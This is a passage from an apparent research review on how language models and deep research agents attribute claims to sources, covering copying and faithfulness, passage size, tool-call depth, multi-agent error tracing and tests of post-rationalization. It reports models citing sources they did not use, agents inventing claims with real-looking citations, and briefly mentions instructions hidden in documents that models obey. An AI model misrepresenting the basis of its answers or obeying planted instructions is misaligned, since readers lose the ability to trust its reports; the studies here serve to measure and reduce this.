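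On Gigaword, a collection of news headlines, the model trained on the most abstractive group took 50.3% of its words from the source and scored 71.8% for faithfulness. The model trained on the most extractive group took 86.9% and scored 89.2%. The results of the four models form a curve that shows the faithfulness expected from copying alone.

Ladhak and colleagues then plotted two published methods for improving faithfulness on the same graph. An ordinary BART model scored 83.3%. Loss Truncation, which drops training examples that the model predicts poorly, scored 87.2%, and a method that checks individual grammatical links scored 86.3%. But both methods also copied more, and neither did better on this dataset than copying would, since a straight line between the neighboring points on the curve gives about 87.8% and 87.5% at their levels of copying.

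Their own method scored above the curve. It generated a summary with each of the four models, used a trained classifier to reject the unfaithful ones, and kept the most abstractive of the rest. These summaries took 64.6% of their words from the source and scored 84.2% for faithfulness, compared with about 81.7% on the curve for the same amount of copying. When human judgments replaced the classifier, the score rose to 98.0% with slightly less copying. For nearly every source, at least one of the four models had written a faithful summary, and the difficulty was recognizing it.

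Dreyer, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Tradeoff Between Abstractiveness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, got different levels of copying out of a single model. While the model wrote, they multiplied its probability of producing a copied run of n words by

2^(−n²/h²)

where h sets the strength of the penalty. With h = 4, a copied run of four words keeps half its probability and a run of eight keeps only a sixteenth. For a BART model trained on CNN and Daily Mail articles, this raised a measure of abstractiveness from 17.6% to 43.5%, while the share of summary sentences that human judges found accurate fell from 91.2% to 87.0%. With a stronger penalty, abstractiveness reached 70.8% and accuracy fell to 76.7%.

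Accuracy fell as abstractiveness rose in every model Dreyer and colleagues tested, but it also depended heavily on training. At 50% abstractiveness, the trend line gives 84.4% accuracy for the CNN and Daily Mail model and 56.7% for a model trained on XSum, a collection of BBC articles. XSum uses each article's opening sentence as the summary of the rest, and Ladhak and colleagues cite an estimate that almost 77% of these summaries contain unsupported information. A model trained on them learns to add unsupported information too. Dreyer and colleagues found a similar effect when they trained two models on another news collection, cutting the input articles to 800 words for one and 500 for the other. The shorter limit removed facts that the training summaries still mentioned, and accuracy at 50% abstractiveness was 64.4%, compared with 68.9% for the longer limit.

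These studies measure abstractiveness by overlap in wording. A sentence that joins two facts in the sources' own words counts as extractive, although it involves synthesis, and a simple paraphrase counts as abstractive. The studies are therefore evidence about rewording more than about combining sources. They also test whether a summary is faithful to its source, and being faithful to a source is easier than citing the right part of it.

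### Results since 2024

Copying is still associated with fewer errors in more recent language models. Long, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations*, found that answers that copied more from the supplied documents contained fewer statements unfaithful to them, so they trained a model to copy more. *BLooP* (2026) steers a model toward pairs of words that occur in the source. Human raters judged the resulting summaries more faithful and no less readable. The steered Llama model also used fewer of the words that people had added in their own summaries but that were not in the source, 2.0% compared with 4.0% without steering.

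Zhu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) tested inference directly in *TROVE*. They gave 11 models finished texts and asked them to trace each sentence to its source sentences and label the relationship as quotation, compression, inference or something else. Much of the difficulty was in finding the source sentences. Gemini 1.5 Pro's overall score rose from 9.6 to 51.2 out of 100 when a search program first narrowed down the candidates. Labeling the relationship remained hard even with that help.

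Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GenProve*, asked 14 models to produce similar records while writing their answers. The models included GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which newer models have since overtaken. For each sentence in its answer, a model had to identify the supporting source sentences and label its use of them as quotation, compression or inference. The models traced quotations well but did poorly on inferences, which fits the rise in partly supported sentences in Worledge and colleagues' entailed answers.

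Some of that gap may come from the scoring. Wei and colleagues count a link as correct only if the document, the sentence and the label all match the reference answer, so a model gets no credit for finding the right evidence if it labels an inference as a compression. People also disagree about these labels. In Zhu and colleagues' dataset, agreement between annotators was 0.60 to 0.74 for the source sentences but only 0.49 to 0.62 for the labels, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

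Training can also narrow the gap between small models and large ones. Wei and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on examples of the format, then rewarded it for matching both the reference answers and their sources. It outperformed all 14 models on answers and sources together. Models may therefore do poorly on this task partly because they haven't been trained for it, although Wei and colleagues also found that inference was much harder for models than quotation.

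### Passages of one to thirty-two sentences

The size of the cited passage also affects how well models cite. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Finer Citations Always Better?*, split documents into numbered passages of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 sentences and asked models to answer questions, citing passages by number. The models always saw the whole document, so only the numbering changed. The experiment used 585 questions and four open models with about 8, 20, 70 and 120 billion parameters, none close to today's best.

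Citing larger passages normally means citing more text, which could improve the score by itself. Wang and colleagues therefore calculated the volume of text cited for each statement, V = (number of cited passages) × k, where k is the number of sentences per passage, and compared statements only within the same range of V. For example, two passages of eight sentences and 16 single sentences both give V = 16.

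An AI judge scored each statement. Precision (P) was the share of cited passages that contained some relevant information. Recall (R) was 1 if the cited passages together fully supported the statement, 0.5 if they partly supported it and 0 otherwise. The main measure, F1, combines them as 2PR/(P + R), which is low if either is low. The judge agreed with human annotators on F1 for 81.0% of a sample of 200 statements.

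The results for the Llama model with 70 billion parameters show the pattern:

| Sentences cited | F1 with smallest passages | Best F1 | Relative change in answer correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4–7 | 0.507 (k = 1) | 0.687 (k = 4) | +5.9% |
| 8–15 | 0.372 (k = 1) | 0.667 (k = 8) | +9.2% |
| 16–31 | 0.398 (k = 2) | 0.677 (k = 4) | +2.3% |
| 32–63 | 0.495 (k = 4) | 0.688 (k = 32) | +0.7% |

In all 16 combinations of four models and four ranges, a larger passage size worked better than the smallest available one. The best size was four or eight sentences in 12 combinations and 16 or 32 in the other four, with a median improvement of 40% over the smallest size. The best size also depended on the task. In the 16–31 range, the 70-billion-parameter model did best with four-sentence passages on questions that link separate facts, and with 16-sentence passages on summaries of government reports,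 where the evidence tends to form long continuous stretches.

Moving from single sentences to the passage size with the best citations changed overall answer correctness only slightly, by between −2.3% and +4.4% depending on the model. Correctness changed more within some ranges, such as statements citing 16 to 31 sentences, where the smallest model's score fell from 0.817 to 0.634 and two others fell by about 14% and 16%. These breakdowns are less reliable than the totals because an answer with statements in several ranges has its correctness score counted in each.

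Wang and colleagues also report that small passages hurt larger models more. In the 16–31 range, the improvement from using the best size was 2.2% for the 8-billion model, 34.0% for the 20-billion model, 70.2% for the 70-billion model and 96.7% for the 120-billion model. They suggest that larger models draw on wider stretches of text and so lose more when the numbering splits them up. Passage size can also change how the models rank. In this range, the largest model came last of the four with two-sentence passages and first with 16-sentence passages.

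The link with model size is weaker than those figures suggest. It also appears for passages of 4–7 sentences, but there is no clear order at 8–15 sentences, and at 32–63 the largest model improves least. Across all statements, the largest model again improves least, by 18.2%. The 8-billion-parameter model's 2.2% also depends on an unusually high score for chat questions with two-sentence passages. Without those questions, its improvement would be about 25%, compared with 52% for the 70-billion-parameter model and 68% for the largest. The order stays the same, but the differences are smaller.

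### How much the scoring contributes

Controlling the volume of text doesn't remove every advantage of larger passages. Suppose a statement depends on two sentences in a block of eight. A model that cites all eight separately gets a precision of 2/8, because six of its citations are irrelevant, while a model that cites the block as one passage gets a precision of 1. Recall is 1 in both cases, so F1 is 0.4 for the separate sentences and 1 for the block, although the reader receives the same text.

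Wang and colleagues recognize this problem. One of their two replies is that recall, which this effect can't inflate, fell at the largest passage size in 14 of the 16 combinations. That is good evidence that very large passages do harm, but not that small ones do. In nine of the 16 combinations, recall was highest with passages of one or two sentences. Much of the improvement in F1 therefore comes from precision, which for the largest model rose from 0.31 with two-sentence passages to 0.85 with 16-sentence passages in the 16–31 range.

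Their other reply is more persuasive. A model that can cite single sentences could cite only the relevant ones and score full precision, but these models didn't. When they cited 8 to 15 single sentences for a statement, only 30–39% of them were relevant. The models found roughly the right part of the document but couldn't pick out the right sentences within it.

The comparison by volume also leaves out the cases most favorable to short citations, which are statements that cite a single sentence. Wang and colleagues excluded these because no larger passage size can produce them. Their totals over all statements include these cases, and larger passages still improved F1 by 18% to 59%, though the scoring advantage applies there too. The experiment gives good evidence that these models were bad at selecting individual sentences. It gives much weaker evidence that small passages disrupt the reasoning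 behind an answer, especially since correctness barely changed.

### Why the easiest citation to check can be the hardest to get right

A single sentence that fully supports a claim is the easiest citation for a person to check, but the model has to find that sentence. A 10,000-word document with 20 words per sentence has 500 sentences, so there are 124,750 pairs the model could cite for a claim that joins two facts. Dividing the document into eight-sentence passages leaves only 63 passages and 1,953 pairs. A model doesn't try every pair, but it has far more ways to be slightly wrong when it cites sentences. When it cites paragraphs, it may still choose the right one even if it is off by a sentence.

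Citing the right sentence may also not be enough to support a claim. Suppose a biography names George Harrison in one sentence and continues, "He was born on 25 February 1943." The second sentence gives the date but not the name. Citing the whole paragraph would include both. Wang and colleagues give a similar example in which a model correctly answers a question about a medieval count but cites only the sentence that names him, leaving out the sentences that establish the family relationship.

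System designers can remedy this by choosing the passage size to suit the task. Wang and colleagues used half of the questions in each of their four question sets to pick the best size for that set, then tested it on the other half. F1 rose by an average of 23% over single sentences, which was 73% of the gain from the best possible choice for each set.

Another option is to let the model cite a longer passage and highlight the part that matters. Worledge and colleagues used roughly this format. They highlighted each quotation inside its source passage and told annotators to consider the surrounding text. This gives the reader a place to start without requiring one sentence to contain all the evidence.

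Neither study tested whether passage size affects how quickly or accurately people can check a citation. While labeling their own sample, Wang and colleagues found that when citations were one or two sentences long, they often had to read further before they could judge a claim. When citations were 16 sentences or longer, they spent most of their effort finding the relevant part. They present this as an impression because they didn't time themselves.

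## Experiments that vary how many sources and steps lie behind an answer

In the experiments on wording and passage size, a model received its documents and wrote one answer. In a deep research system, one or more agents (models that can use tools and decide what to do next) search the web over many steps, and the system then writes a long report with citations. If combining sources tends to lose provenance, citations should get worse as the number of sources and steps grows.

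Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, tested whether this happens. All of them work at the consultancy PricewaterhouseCoopers. They gave 14 models a web search tool and drew on a set of 130 research questions. A program split each report into sentences, matched the sentences with their citations and downloaded the cited pages. Each pair of sentence and page then went through three checks:

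- **Link:** does the page open?
- **Relevance:** does the page cover the same topic as the sentence? A judge model answers after reading up to 5,000 characters of the page.
- **Support:** does the page back up the facts in the sentence? A judge model gives 1 if the facts are supported or consistent with the page, and 0 if the page contradicts them, doesn't mention them or leaves the judge uncertain.

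The 11 commercial models did well on the first two checks, with at least 94% of links working and at least 80% of pages relevant. On the third, scores ranged from 38.9% for GPT-5 Mini to 76.8% for Claude Opus 4.5. A reader who clicks on a citation will therefore usually find a real page on the right topic, but this is poor evidence that the page supports the sentence.

### From 2 to 150 tool calls

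Onweller and colleagues then took two of the models, both since overtaken by newer ones, and varied the maximum number of tool calls, such as web searches, that each could make before writing. The support scores were:

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 30 | 43.0% | 69.2% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 70 | 35.5% | 61.7% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
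| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

Link and relevance scores stayed above 92% at every setting. Support fell by 61.9 percentage points for GPT-5.4, or 79% of its starting score, and by 22.1 points for Claude Opus 4.6, or 28%. The paper gives the average drop as about 42%, but this figure is in percentage points.

Onweller and colleagues attribute the fall to information overload. GPT-5.4's scores don't fit that explanation well, since more than half of its fall came between 2 and 10 allowed calls and another third between 100 and 150. Between 10 and 100 calls, it lost less than nine points. Claude declined more steadily, but most of its decline came by 50 calls.

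### Other reasons the score could fall

The scores at two calls may rest on very few claims. The paper gives no counts for each depth, but GPT-5.4's 78.6% could be 11 supported claims out of 14, and Claude's 80.0% could be 4 out of 5. With so few claims, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 52% to 92% for GPT-5.4 and from about 38% to 96% for Claude. Chance is much less likely to explain GPT-5.4's score at 150 calls, because its relevance score there was 99.2%, which is only possible with at least 118 claims. Claude's score fell at five of the six steps, which would rarely happen by chance alone.

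The claims also changed with the number of searches. After two searches, a model can report little more than the main facts on a page or two. After 150, it can add figures, comparisons and conclusions, which would be harder for any writer to support. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of worse citing from the effect of making harder claims.

Some of the scoring rules penalize synthesis. The judge reads one page at a time, so the sentence about George Harrison's age would be marked as unsupported by both of its sources. *A Tale of Two Graphs* (2026) raises the same objection to a similar rule in DeepResearch Bench, a common set of test questions for these systems, and warns that it may systematically underestimate accuracy. Another rule applies a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it. If a model writes two sentences of its own reasoning and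 then a fact with a citation, the program checks all three sentences against the cited page, which may support only the last.

It is unclear how much of each page the judge received when checking support, because the paper mentions the 5,000-character limit only for the relevance check. If a similar limit applied to the support check, evidence on the tenth page of a long document would have counted as absent.

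Any of these rules could make the scores too low, but they would explain the decline only if they lowered scores more in deeper reports. That is plausible, because deeper reports probably contain more sentences that combine sources or draw conclusions, but nobody has measured it. The setup clearly also matters. GPT-5.4 scored 47.7% in the main comparison, where the commercial models made 73 to 211 tool calls. That is higher than its score at any setting from 10 calls upward in the depth test.

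The share of sentences that a single cited page supports fell with GPT-5.4 and probably with Claude, but the experiment doesn't establish why.

### More documents in a single prompt

Raising the number of tool calls adds documents, text and steps at once. Levy, Mazor and colleagues (2025), in *More Documents, Same Length*, isolated the effect of the number of documents. They started with questions that each came with 20 Wikipedia excerpts, only two to four of which were needed for the answer. They then removed some of the unneeded excerpts and lengthened the remaining ones with text from the same articles, which kept the prompt the same length and the useful passages in about the same place.

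Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 models generally gave better answers with fewer documents, by up to 10%, while Qwen2 models were unaffected. When the unneeded documents were random Wikipedia excerpts, the larger models improved as the number of documents rose. The difficulty therefore seems to come more from related documents that are easy to confuse than from the number of documents. The study scored answers, not citations, so it bears on attribution only indirectly.

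Other results also count against a steady decline. In *From Single to Multi* (Belem, Maekawa and colleagues, 2024), five models summarized between 2 and 10 documents. As documents were added, the share of summary points that matched nothing in the reference list changed by no more than about five percentage points for most models, although the summaries missed more of what they should have covered. In *MAVIS*, answers became better supported as the number of retrieved documents rose from 5 to 15, and slightly less well supported beyond 15. Extra documents can supply missing evidence, but they can also make answers less well supported. None of these tests used nearly as much material as an agent can collect in 150 tool calls.

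### Finding the agent that made the mistake

Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, developed a way to find where in a long process a citation went wrong, which a final score can't show. They applied it to the top three open-source systems on DeepResearch Bench as of May 2026: Nvidia's AI-Q, MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit.

The three systems divide the work in similar ways. A searcher finds web pages and shortens them, a researcher turns the results into notes, and an orchestrator manages the process and produces the final report. MS-Agent also has a reporter, which drafts the chapters. Hirsch and colleagues compare each agent's output only with what that agent received, and they sort the mistakes into four types:

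| Type of error | What happened | Example from AI-Q |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | The agent's inputs don't fully support the sentence | A researcher invented commands for Google's cloud software and cited the real manual |
| Uncited input reliance | The support comes from input that had no citation | A claim about financial models came from an uncited part of a researcher's notes |
| Uncited output | The input had a citation, but the sentence has none | The orchestrator paraphrased a note on Berkshire Hathaway's 1992 shareholder letter and dropped the citation |
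| Insufficient citations | The sentence cites some of its sources but not all that it needs | Figures on central bank reserves came from a different World Bank document than the one cited |

For each sentence, a judge model, GPT-5 mini, first copies out every passage in the agent's inputs that supports it. If those passages together don't entail the sentence, the error is a hallucination. Otherwise, the program removes the passages that have no citation and tests again. If the sentence now fails, the error is uncited input reliance. If it passes but has no citation of its own, it is an uncited output. Finally, the program keeps only passages whose citations all appear with the sentence. If those no longer entail it, its citations are insufficient.

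Hirsch and colleagues' program traces an error back from a sentence in the final report that its citations don't support. It first tests the agent that wrote the sentence. If that agent made no mistake, the program tests the agents that wrote the supporting passages, and keeps moving back until it finds a mistake or reaches an original web page.

One of their cases concerns an office that the US Space Force set up to coordinate its work near the moon. AI-Q's search tool stated that the office would share tracking data with NASA and others, but none of the retrieved pages said this. A researcher agent repeated the claim and cited the URLs of real articles. The orchestrator agent then summarized the researcher's notes accurately and kept the citations. Both agents were faithful to their inputs, but the reader got an invented claim with citations that appeared to support it.

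The method is useful but imperfect. On 50 sentences that people had also labeled, it chose the same label 76% of the time.

Citation recall in the final reports was 58.7% for AI-Q, 28.5% for MS-Agent and 7.1% for TrajectoryKit. Tracing attributed 84.7% of AI-Q's errors, 52.6% of MS-Agent's and all of TrajectoryKit's to the orchestrator. It probably understates how much earlier steps contributed, because it works backward from the end and stops at the first mistake it finds. If the orchestrator made a mistake in a sentence, any earlier mistake behind that sentence goes uncounted.

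About 70% of the errors by AI-Q's orchestrator concerned citations and the rest were hallucinations, while almost all the errors by MS-Agent's orchestrator concerned citations. Some of MS-Agent's reports cited internal notes by codes that mean nothing to a reader, even though each note listed the web addresses of its sources. A program could look up those addresses, so this part of the loss comes from how the system was built, not from synthesis.

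### One document or many

Hirsch and colleagues also sampled up to about 200 outputs from each agent, including those that did not reach the final report. The results below exclude AI-Q's planner and the extracts that MS-Agent copies from single pages.

| System | Task | Model | Outputs with mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Q | Extract from one page | Search service | 3.8% |
| AI-Q | Summary of several pages | Search service | 62.0% |
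| AI-Q | Research notes | Nemotron Nano 30B | 70.8% |
| AI-Q | Final report | GPT-5.2 | 30.9% |
| MS-Agent | Summary of one page | GPT-5 nano | 0.9% |
| MS-Agent | Research notes | GPT-5 mini | 46.6% |
| MS-Agent | Chapter drafts | GPT-5 mini | 61.6% |
| MS-Agent | Final edit | GPT-5 | 16.8% |
| TrajectoryKit | Summary of one page | gpt-oss-20b | 14.9% |
| TrajectoryKit | Research notes | gpt-oss-20b | 50.0% |
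| TrajectoryKit | Final report | gpt-oss-20b | 92.5% |

The gap between 3.8% and 62.0% in AI-Q could come partly from writing new text, as well as from combining documents. The summaries are newly written, while the extracts are word-for-word copies that can go wrong only when a passage loses necessary context.

The other two systems help separate these effects because their searchers summarize single pages. The mistake rates in those summaries were 0.9% and 14.9%, far below 62.0%, so rewriting one page evidently doesn't have to cause many errors.

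Model weakness can't fully explain the mistakes either. In MS-Agent, the smallest model made the fewest mistakes because it had the easiest task. TrajectoryKit used the same model throughout, and its mistake rate rose from 14.9% for single pages to 50.0% for research notes and 92.5% for the final report.

But among agents that do combine sources, stronger models seem to do better. In AI-Q, GPT-5.2 made less than half as many mistakes in the final reports as the much smaller Nemotron model made in the research notes. Hallucinations made up 31% of GPT-5.2's mistakes and 79% of Nemotron's. In TrajectoryKit, which uses a small model for everything, they made up 95% of the errors in final reports, and often consisted of a made-up statistic attached to a real source. Hirsch and colleagues suggest that model capability explains the pattern, but note that they didn't test this by changing the model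 while keeping the system the same.

In *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents*, Yu, Tang and colleagues (2026) found unsupported synthesis in 25 of 100 reports from one system and 80 of 100 from another. This comparison has the same problem, because the two systems used different models.

Even the TrajectoryKit comparison doesn't isolate the effect of combining documents, because the later agents also had longer inputs and more to write. They had to track which source went with each statement too, whereas a summary of one page can't cite the wrong page. This tracking is part of what makes synthesis hard to attribute, and systems often do it incompletely. In Guan (2026), *Attributable by Construction*, for example, an existing method found only 38% of the sources for claims that two or more documents supported.

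### Two small repairs

Hirsch and colleagues used their findings to make two separate changes to AI-Q. One replaced the researchers' notes with the original extracts from the pages that the notes cited, so that the orchestrator worked from the most reliable material in the system. The other added a sentence to the orchestrator's instructions, telling it not to use information without citations. They tested both on 50 questions:

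| Version of AI-Q | Report quality | Citation recall | Citation precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 52.6 | 64.5% | 87.6% |
| Extracts instead of notes | 52.4 | 69.7% | 94.1% |
| Added instruction | 52.6 | 69.6% | 91.0% |

Both changes raised citation recall by about five points and left report quality almost the same. This counts against the idea that AI-Q could improve its citations only by writing worse reports. The evidence is thin, however, because the standard errors on the recall scores are between three and four points, so these gains could be partly or wholly chance. The fact that both changes improved both citation measures makes the evidence somewhat stronger.

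The added one-sentence instruction worked roughly as intended, reducing the orchestrator's uncited outputs from 48% to 13% in the tracing results. Other citation errors then made up a larger share of the remaining errors, so the instruction did not solve the problem.

Later steps can also remove good citations. *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (2026) examined how deep research agents revise their reports. After one agent, Sonar, reviewed its own reports, 68% of them had no citations. OpenAI's agent lost an average of 7 supported claims and 11 citations across the revision tests. DR Tulu stayed fairly stable, so revision doesn't have to remove citations.

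### How much of each source the model sees

An agent that gathers more sources may be able to read less of each one. Chaganti (2026), in *On-Device Deep Research at 4B*, studied the effect of this tradeoff using a 4-billion-parameter model, small enough to run on a laptop. The model wrote cited briefs on 63 research topics, each taken from a real paper whose references served as the expected sources.

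Chaganti varied how many characters of each source the model saw, and whether it received the expected papers or the ones a search program retrieved. An automatic judge then checked whether each cited source supported the claim it was cited for.

| Characters shown per source | Supported, expected papers | Supported, retrieved papers |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 36.7% | 44.6% |
| 800 | 51.3% | 55.4% |
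| 1,200 | 52.4% | 57.2% |
| 1,500 | 58.0% | 58.1% |

Showing the model more of each source helped in both cases, and most of the benefit came from the first increase. The average number of cited claims also rose, so the model didn't improve by writing less. A second judge, from a different model family, found similar improvements, although the two judges agreed on only about 75% of individual claims.

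Showing more text did nothing to help the model find the right sources. The share of expected papers that it cited is the product of two other shares:

expected papers cited = expected papers retrieved × retrieved ones that the model cited

The search program found 43% of the expected papers, and the model cited more than 90% of those. The result stayed near 40% however much text the model saw.

Chaganti also tried correcting shorter briefs after the model had written them. Removing unsupported claims raised the share of supported claims from 43.7% to 68.9% but lowered the share of expected papers cited from 38.5% to 26.7%. The support score alone does not measure this loss.

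The study used only one small model and one random seed, and even its best setting left about 42% of cited claims unsupported. The text shown always came from the start of the document, so longer excerpts also reached past the abstract, which may have mattered more than their length. Chaganti cites earlier work in which showing full pages instead of selected excerpts made citations worse.

Still, the result suggests another possible explanation for the depth experiment. An agent with room for 60,000 characters of source text could read 1,500 characters from each of 40 sources, but only 400 from each of 150. Support might then fall because the agent reads too little of each source, not because it combines too many. A test of this would need to raise the number of sources while keeping the amount of text from each one the same.

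### Passing a record along with the claim

A newer experiment, in Cao and Dou's *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), adds steps without adding sources. Single claims passed through a chain of five agents, each of which wrote a short summary for the next. The claims came from a fact-checking dataset whose creators had found too little evidence to confirm or refute them. In one version, each agent received only the previous agent's text. In the other, it also received a record of the claim's source, evidence and history, and of whether the claim had support.

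When all five agents in the chain used the same model, 97.0% of claims still had their original meaning at the end with the record, compared with 62.7% without it. These are averages over five small models, with 4 to 8 billion parameters. When each agent used a different model, the figures were 95.7% with the record and 31.3% without it. Agents often added details when they didn't have the record. By the end of the same-model chains, about 31% of the content was unsupported by the original claim without the record, compared with 2% with it.

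Much of the difference appeared after a single step, when 74.7% of claims in the same-model chains were unchanged without the record and 98.1% with it. The format may explain part of this, because agents with the record had to return the claim in its own labeled field, which encourages copying, while the others wrote free text. A third version, with the labeled field but no information about sources, would show how much the record itself contributed.

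The task also involved no synthesis, since an agent could get a perfect score by repeating the claim word for word. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether such records would survive when agents merge claims from several documents. It does suggest that claims don't necessarily drift just because they pass through many steps. The models didn't always copy the record correctly, and in one position only 64.6% of outputs kept all of it. A system that needs a dependable record would do better to store it with ordinary software and let the models handle the text.

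## Tests of whether a model used the sources it cites

Software can preserve the link between a claim and its source through many steps, but the link is only as reliable as the model's original choice of source. In the earlier example of Berlin as the capital of Germany, a model answers from its weights and then correctly cites a passage that agrees. A model that relied on the passage could have produced the same output, so a reader can't tell from the output whether the model used the passage.

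Wallat and colleagues use the term post-rationalization for writing a claim first and then attaching a source that looks suitable. This can also produce wrong citations. In one of their examples, a model cites a passage about Berlin's nightlife for a claim about Germany's capital, only because the passage contains the word "Berlin". Under their definition, a citation is faithful if the model retrieved the document, the document supports the claim, and the document had a causal effect on the claim. Citation recall and precision test only whether the document supports the claim.

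For someone who wants to know the capital of Germany, a correct citation is enough, however the model chose it. Faithfulness matters more when readers can't easily judge the support, as in law and medicine. For example, a model could answer from memory that a drug is safe and then cite the only retrieved study that supports this. The citation would be correct, but a reader might wrongly assume that the answer came from weighing the studies.

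### Planting words in another document

Wallat and colleagues tested for post-rationalization in Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to answer with citations. The model answered real Google searches using five Wikipedia passages for each. The researchers then took a short statement, usually two to four tokens long, for which the model had cited a source, and added it to the end of a different document. They ran the model again to see whether it would cite the altered document for that statement. A phrase such as "Emperor penguin" supports nothing without context, so they took a citation of the altered document as a sign of post-rationalization.

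Wallat and colleagues tested how often a model cited a document that they had altered to attract a citation. The model cited it in 12% of cases when the document was a random one, 55% when the model had originally cited it for something else, and 57% when the model had judged it relevant but not cited it. The researchers summarize this as up to 57% of citations lacking faithfulness, but the test didn't measure the share of ordinary citations that are unfaithful.

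The percentages also seem to leave out many of the runs. The model repeated the old statement in only 63–70% of its new answers, and the 12% figure (116 of 936) covers only those answers. If the 57% figure was calculated the same way, the model cited the altered document in about 36–40% of all runs of that kind.

### The reproduction with a control

Khan and Bhuyan (2026) ran a version of the test with better controls in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*. They told Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters, to end every sentence with exactly one citation. They then copied four consecutive words from a sentence in its answer into a retrieved passage that the model had not cited for that sentence, and ran the model again.

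In one case, the model was asked who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*. It correctly named Heath Ledger and cited an article about him that states the fact. Khan and Bhuyan then added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but now cited the cartoon summary, although the article about Ledger was still in the prompt.

Measuring the effect of the planted words requires knowing how often the model would have cited the passage without them. In the main version of the test, this baseline is zero by design. Removing the four words restores the original prompt, and Khan and Bhuyan had switched off the randomness in the model's output, so it would write its original answer again. They also planted the words in a passage from an unrelated question, which changes both the passage and the wording. Without the planted words, the models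 cited such passages in only 17 of 7,625 cases.

The control made a large difference when the altered passage was one that the model had already cited for another sentence. Without the planted words, the base model cited these passages somewhere in its new answer in every case, because the researchers had chosen passages that it already cited. The 79–90% rate with the planted words is therefore not by itself evidence of widespread post-rationalization. When the researchers counted only citations attached to the sentence they had copied from, planting raised the rate by 11 to 20 percentage points.

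The main results below are for passages that the model retrieved but did not cite. The last three columns are for search agents that other researchers trained from the same base model with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs.

| Questions | Base model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ (Google searches, Wikipedia passages) | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
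| QAMPARI (questions with many answers, Wikipedia passages) | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| HAGRID (general questions, Wikipedia passages) | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| RAGTruth (questions with web passages) | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

Khan and Bhuyan describe the rate on Wikipedia questions as roughly one citation in seven, but the base model's counts on the three Wikipedia sets total 145 of 1,123, which is closer to one in eight. Khan and Bhuyan don't know why the rate on RAGTruth is so much lower, but its passages come from the wider web and its answers are longer. The rates are far below those for Command R+, but the two studies used different models, planted different text and scored the results differently, so the gap can't be attributed to any one of these differences.

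Reinforcement learning brought no detectable improvement. The only statistically clear difference was that R-Search did 3 percentage points worse than the base model on RAGTruth. This is not surprising, because the reward did not depend on which passage the model cited. It depended on correct answers and, for R-Search, some steps of the search.

The experiment could have missed a useful improvement, though. Khan and Bhuyan calculate that they would probably have detected a change of about 7 points. A drop that large would halve the base model's rate on NQ and HAGRID, so the experiment could have missed a reduction of a third. They also gave every model the same five passages and turned off the agents' own searching. This made the comparison fair, but it doesn't show how the agents would cite sources they found themselves.

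### What a moved citation proves

The Batman case shows that a few matching words can change which passage a model cites, but it doesn't prove that the original citation was unfaithful. The model may have relied on the article about Ledger and cited it for that reason, then cited the wrong passage in the second run because of the planted words. Wallat and colleagues acknowledge that their test assumes the added text doesn't change how the model arrives at its answer, and that checking this would require examining the model's internal states.

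Khan and Bhuyan raise another possibility, that the model was following its instructions. Their prompt told it to answer only from the passages, and the altered cartoon summary did include words from the answer. Because the summary already mentioned the Joker, the added fragment even hinted at who played him. Citing it was still a poor choice when a much better source was available. Khan and Bhuyan haven't checked by hand how many of their cases fit this explanation.

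The test can also miss unfaithful citations. A model that answered from memory and then looked for the best-matching source would probably keep citing the article about Ledger, since it matches the answer better than a cartoon summary with four extra words. The share of citations that move could therefore be higher or lower than the share that are unfaithful. It is still a good measure of how easily matching words can redirect a citation, which is itself a weakness.

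Changing the fact in the cited document would be a more direct test. If the article were edited to name a different actor and the model still answered "Heath Ledger" and cited it, the article wasn't the basis for the answer. Wallat and colleagues include such a condition in their account of faithfulness, but their experiment tested only whether irrelevant additions change the citations.

### Removing passages and measuring the effect

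Removal tests hide part of the prompt and measure how much less likely the model becomes to write the same answer. They don't depend on the model's own citations. The simplest version, leave-one-out, hides one passage at a time, so it needs a separate run for every passage.

*ContextCite* instead hides a random half of the sentences in the prompt, on average, and repeats this 32 times with different random choices. Each time, it records the probability p that the model would write the original statement. It then looks for the weights that best fit the formula

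log(p / (1 − p)) ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_d·v_d

where vᵢ is 1 if sentence i stays in the prompt and 0 if not. The weight wᵢ is the sentence's score, and b is a constant. The fitting method sets most weights to zero, which works because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences. In one example about the weather in Antarctica, 32 runs were enough to find the two sentences mainly responsible for an answer, out of 98 in the prompt.

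Researchers rarely know what caused a model's answer, but they do when they hide an instruction in a document and the model obeys it. ContextCite ranked such instructions as the most influential part of the prompt more than 95% of the time. This result is good evidence that ContextCite finds strong causes, but most sources influence an answer much less than a command to ignore everything else does.

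ContextCite has trouble with conclusions that a model reaches in stages. Suppose a model writes, "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old." To score the second sentence, ContextCite hides parts of the prompt but keeps the first sentence of the answer. The model can still work out the age from that sentence, so the document with the birth year may get no credit. The same would happen if a model first wrote out George Harrison's birth date and the release date of *Wonderwall Music* and then calculated his age. Someone tracing the calculation to its sources would have to trace the earlier sentences too.

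### Stated evidence and used evidence

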